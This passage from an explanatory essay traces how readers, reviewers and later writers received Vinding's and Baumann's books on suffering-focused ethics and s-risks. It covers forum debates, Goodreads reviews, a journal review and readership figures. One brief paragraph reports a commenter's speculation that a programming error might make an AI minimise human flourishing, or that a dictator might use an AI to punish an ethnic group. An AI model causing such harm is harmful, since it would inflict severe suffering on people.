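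Vinding also disclosed that the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity that prioritized reducing suffering, had partly funded his work on the 2020 book. He pointed readers to three sections explaining where he disagrees with the foundation's approach.

### Was Vinding explaining or persuading?

The most detailed early criticism appeared under the announcement, where a reader reviewed the first half of the book. The reviewer disclaimed any expertise and knew the field mainly from blog posts. The review had four main complaints:

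- Vinding covers many arguments instead of defending a few in depth.
- He often reports that a philosopher holds some view without giving the reasons for it.
- When an argument runs into trouble, he can retreat to a less demanding form of suffering-focused ethics.
- He concedes very little, so that the reviewer felt "persuaded, not explained to".

Vinding asked for an example of a retreat. The reviewer went back to the book, could not find one, and withdrew the charge, suggesting that it might have come from misreading chapter 8. That chapter could easily give the impression of a retreat, because part of Vinding's reply to the objection about destroying the world defends other people's suffering-focused views but not his own principle.

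Another commenter gave examples of the second complaint. In chapter 3, Vinding cites Parfit's compensation principle, John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and a principle about consent from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. He does not explain how any of the three philosophers defended their principles. Vinding replied that Parfit and Shiffrin had offered little or no defence, that he had mentioned Mill's principle only because it fitted his conclusion, and that he left readers to judge whether such starting points were plausible. This reply is fair to the philosophers he cites, but it gives readers who don't find a principle obvious no reason to change their minds.

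As for concessions, Vinding said it would be dishonest to pretend he had found a good argument for creating happiness when doing so involves extreme suffering. He asked the reviewer to name a book that defended a moral view in a more explanatory way. The reviewer didn't name one but stood by the complaint, because they had kept thinking of counterexamples while reading and the book seemed to list opposing views without exploring them.

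Vinding's subtitle calls the book a defense, so it can reasonably argue for one side, but he also invited readers to reflect openly and to be fair even to views they dislike. His handling of objections makes this harder. He fits twenty of them into one chapter, including doubts about whether anyone can measure suffering and about whether his view is just depression "presented as a moral truth", and he acknowledged that he states most of them very concisely. Readers who want the best case for happiness worked out at length will need another source.

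Vinding also answered the complaint that his list of biases favours his own side. He said that most of the list concerns biases that stop people from giving suffering the priority their values already require, not biases against suffering-focused views. A classical utilitarian could agree, for instance, that we avoid thinking about suffering and underestimate how much of it we can prevent. Vinding admitted that he should have made this clearer.

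This answers the charge of unfairness, but it also means the chapter achieves less than it may seem to. If classical utilitarians can accept nearly every bias on the list and remain classical utilitarians, the list gives them a reason to do more about suffering under their existing values, but little reason to adopt Vinding's.

The reviewer continued the discussion by posting their own views. They thought extreme suffering might be many orders of magnitude more important than mild suffering, but not infinitely more. One second of the worst possible suffering, with no after-effects, seemed to them better than a broken leg. They inferred that enough mild suffering could outweigh any amount of extreme suffering.

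Vinding replied, first, that we may care little about one second of any experience, so our intuitions about a second of agony may be unreliable. Second, he said that a broken leg is not mild suffering. Third, he said that even if mild suffering can outweigh one second of agony, it doesn't follow that it can outweigh any amount of agony. The third reply is correct, as the earlier example of stubbed toes showed. But Vinding also claims that even a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any duration of endurable suffering. If a broken leg is endurable, the reviewer's judgement contradicts that claim, and Vinding can defend it only with his first reply.

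Neither persuaded the other. The reviewer finished the first half surer that extreme suffering is very bad and very hard to outweigh, but still inclined to think that suffering in general can be outweighed. Before reading the book, the reviewer had also worried that people who want to reduce suffering would inevitably clash with people who want more happy people to exist. Afterwards, the reviewer still saw some conflict but thought the two sides could overcome it and that one person could value both aims.

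### Criticism from people who agreed

Readers who shared Vinding's conclusions had some of the same complaints. One forum reader, who already put suffering first, found the first three chapters rather weak and long, partly because so much of the evidence was quotations from philosophers. The reader had a background in empirical science and didn't find these convincing, but thought the book improved greatly from chapter 5 and finished it more determined to make reducing suffering a priority.

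The 2021 reviewer, whose objections about moral realism and extraterrestrial life appear in earlier sections, wrote for a book review contest on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The reviewer already agreed with most of Vinding's views, found the first half of the book dry and preferred the second. The reviewer concluded that the book was sincere but sometimes claimed too much, and that Vinding did not argue persuasively, though his positions deserved serious consideration.

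The 2021 reviewer defended the first three chapters against the charge of missing arguments, on the grounds that a compendium of what earlier thinkers believed doesn't need to prove each view from scratch. Vinding's description only partly supports this. He told the forum that chapter 2 presents many views for readers to judge, but also that most of the arguments in the early chapters support his case in chapter 5 for minimising extreme suffering. To the extent that chapter 5 depends on those arguments, gaps in the early chapters also weaken his main argument.

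DiGiovanni, who later wrote the beginner's guide to s-risks, reviewed Vinding's book on Goodreads. He too would have liked fewer quotations and a closer examination of the arguments. He thought the objections perhaps deserved more space, but that opposing views are so familiar that Vinding could reasonably leave their defence to others. He also pointed out that a classical utilitarian can accept everything Vinding reports about the horrors of torture and slaughter, because how much suffering exists is a separate question from how we should weigh it against happiness.

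These readers were sympathetic, so their complaint about too much quotation and too little argument is unlikely to come from hostility to the conclusion. But it mainly concerns the opening chapters and has little bearing on whether the principle in chapters 4 and 5 is right.

### Did the book change anyone's mind?

Two Goodreads reviewers of Vinding's book said they had been classical utilitarians before reading it. One called it among the most important works in practical ethics but still had questions about moral realism and lexical thresholds. The other was convinced by many of its arguments. A third reviewer had previously cared more about flourishing and moved towards Vinding's view.

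A fourth reader, by contrast, had thought suffering should be a high priority but finished the book doubting suffering-focused ethics altogether. The reader's first objection was to the thought experiment in which great scientists must stop work to save someone from burning. The reader argued that people have willingly accepted terrible suffering for something they valued more, and mentioned Jesus and Thích Quảng Đức, the Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963.

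These examples are weaker objections than they seem, because both men chose to suffer and, on the usual accounts, did so for other people's sake. Someone who wants to minimise extreme suffering can approve of one person enduring it to spare many others. A martyr who accepted torture purely for truth or honour would be a better counterexample, at least if he still thought it worthwhile during the torture.

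In the second objection, the reader imagines an animal that cannot suffer, like the cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels that wants to be eaten. The reader asks whether it would be fine to butcher such animals, or to send people to war if someone had made them unable to suffer. If not, something besides suffering must matter. This is a good objection to the view that only suffering counts, but Vinding's principle ranks extreme suffering first and leaves room for other values when it is not at stake.

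Another Goodreads reader agreed that extreme suffering takes priority but was sceptical of Vinding's call for research into suffering in general. Because suffering has many causes, this reader thought people would achieve more by working on one, such as disease or the treatment of animals. Vinding had partly answered this objection on the forum. Asked what he would do with ten billion dollars and ten years, he said he would spend most of the money on building a research field, because much of the discussion so far had depended on the "idiosyncratic and speculative views of a few people".

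### A book launch with little argument

Commenters on Baumann's 2022 announcement mostly congratulated him and discussed how to turn the book into audio. They compared computer-generated voices, and one volunteer quickly produced a version read by software. A recording by the narrator Adrian Nelson later replaced it, and one listener suggested that Nelson's calm reading might suit people who find the subject distressing.

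Others recommended fiction, including Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which a society uploads the minds of the dead into virtual hells, mainly to frighten the living into good behaviour. Another commenter linked to a short comic about sadistic robots. When someone asked why robots would behave like that, the commenter suggested that a programming error might make an AI minimise human flourishing instead of maximising it, or that a dictator might use an AI to punish an ethnic group. But this commenter considered incidental s-risks the most probable, especially for digital minds, and thought it would be very hard to make a moving comic about such risks. Vivid scenarios easily attracted attention in the conversation, even though Baumann had kept his own examples brief.

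Nobody in the thread challenged the case for giving s-risks priority. In the most informative exchange, one commenter suggested that the second half of chapter 5, on worst-case outcomes, and the chapters on politics and long-term impact would be especially new to people who already knew the shorter introductions to s-risks. Baumann agreed. For those readers, the book therefore mainly brought existing ideas together, as he had intended, and only some of its chapters added much to them.

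One commenter proposed an in-person reading group for the book in London and reported two private replies. Tom D. later advertised a discussion on the effective altruism forum and listed shorter articles and podcasts for people without time to read a hundred pages. This made it easier to attend, but attendance would not show how many people had read the book.

Podcast interviewers, such as Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, asked Baumann more questions. In the Sentientism interview, dated December 2023 in a podcast listing, Baumann called himself "just a random guy on the internet" who had managed to write the first book on the topic. He meant this as evidence that the topic was neglected, since he thought a possible catastrophe on such a scale deserved at least one book.

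### A review in a philosophy journal

*Eidos*, a philosophy journal from the Universidad del Norte in Colombia, published Rozas's review of *Avoiding the Worst* in 2023, although journals and newspapers seldom review self-published books. Rozas found Baumann's analysis "very thorough and insightful" and mostly agreed with him. He ends by calling the book excellent and groundbreaking, in a field where much work remains.

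Rozas describes the objections about the definition of s-risks and about fanaticism as minor. That is fair for the definition, which Baumann could change without changing his priorities. The objection about fanaticism is more serious because it threatens one of his main reasons for them.

Rozas also had ties to Horta, who endorsed Baumann's book. Two years before the review, *Las éticas centradas en el sufrimiento y sus implicaciones* (Rozas, Cancino Rodezno and Horta, 2021) presented the main reasons for suffering-focused ethics and applied them to the use of animals. Horta worked at the University of Santiago de Compostela, as Rozas did when writing the review. These ties don't make the review unreliable, and Rozas criticised the book openly. But because Rozas already worked on suffering-focused ethics, the review can't show how philosophers who reject such views would judge the book.

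### How later writers used the books

The 2021 article by Rozas and colleagues is an early scholarly work that cites Vinding's book. It concludes that suffering-focused views require us to reject the harmful use of animals as resources, and argues against the compromise of using them in less harmful ways.

Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, cite Baumann's book for the point that harm to animals could become immense just by lasting a long time. This holds even if people use fewer animals each year. If the number of land animals killed annually fell from 80 billion to 8 billion but the practice continued for 10,000 years, the total would be 80 trillion, ten times as many as would be killed in a century at the present rate.

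They add dangers that don't require sentient machines or settlers on other planets. Invertebrate farming is already growing. Genetic engineers might create animals that live in chronic pain, or make animals less sensitive to pain and so easier to mistreat in other ways. A warming climate could open large cold regions to species that have many offspring, most of which die soon after birth.

Horta and Rozas mention digital minds only in a note, where they judge them less feasible than new animals made by altering existing ones. This makes their case for protecting future animals easier to accept for readers who doubt that computers can feel. They also respond to people who expect moral progress to solve the problem on its own. Such progress probably depends on people spreading concern for animals, so using it as a reason not to spread that concern would be self-defeating.

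Leighton's *Promoting compassionate longtermism*, from December 2022, is the most popular of the later effective altruism posts that link to Baumann's announcement. He argued that people may not be able to delay the locking in of values for long, and that preventing intense suffering now may help stop uncompassionate values from becoming permanent. His argument gives campaigners for pain relief a long-term reason for their work, and it is more urgent than Baumann's advice to build the capacity of people who will act later.

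Three other posts from the summer of 2023 link to the announcement. One gives reasons to expect that our successors will not care about suffering, another disputes the hope that technological progress favours methods that cause less suffering, and the third collects writings on artificial sentience. All three cover questions Baumann discusses in the book, but the links don't show how much the writers took from it.

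The forum's topic page on suffering-focused ethics lists Vinding's 2020 book as one of three works of further reading. *Two Excerpts* (2023), a post on the animal advocate Matt Ball's blog, quotes Vinding's comparison of the best and worst experiences and suggests that his book might be the most important work of philosophy.

### How many people have read them?

Vinding's and Baumann's books are free, so even if the authors published sales figures, those would not show how many people have read the books. The available numbers measure other kinds of attention.

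| Item | Figure | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| *Suffering-Focused Ethics* on Goodreads, February 2026 | 122 ratings, averaging 4.3 out of 5, and 27 written reviews | How many people read the book without rating it |
| Forum announcement of that book, 2020 | 105 points and 20 comments | Whether those who voted went on to read it |
| Leighton's *Promoting compassionate longtermism*, December 2022 | 117 points | Whether interest in his post led anyone to Baumann's book |
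| Forum announcement of *Compassionate Purpose*, May 2026 | 87 points and 5 comments | Whether interest in Vinding's work as a whole has fallen |

Points on the forum are not a count of people either, because votes from established members carry more weight.

On Goodreads, 84 percent of ratings for Vinding's 2020 book were four or five stars. These ratings reflect the views of people who chose to read it more than how a typical reader would react. One reviewer knew Vinding personally, and another read the book because of a recommendation from a friend who also reviewed it there. The reader with the background in empirical science posted much the same review on Goodreads as on the forum, so the written reviews on the two sites partly overlap.
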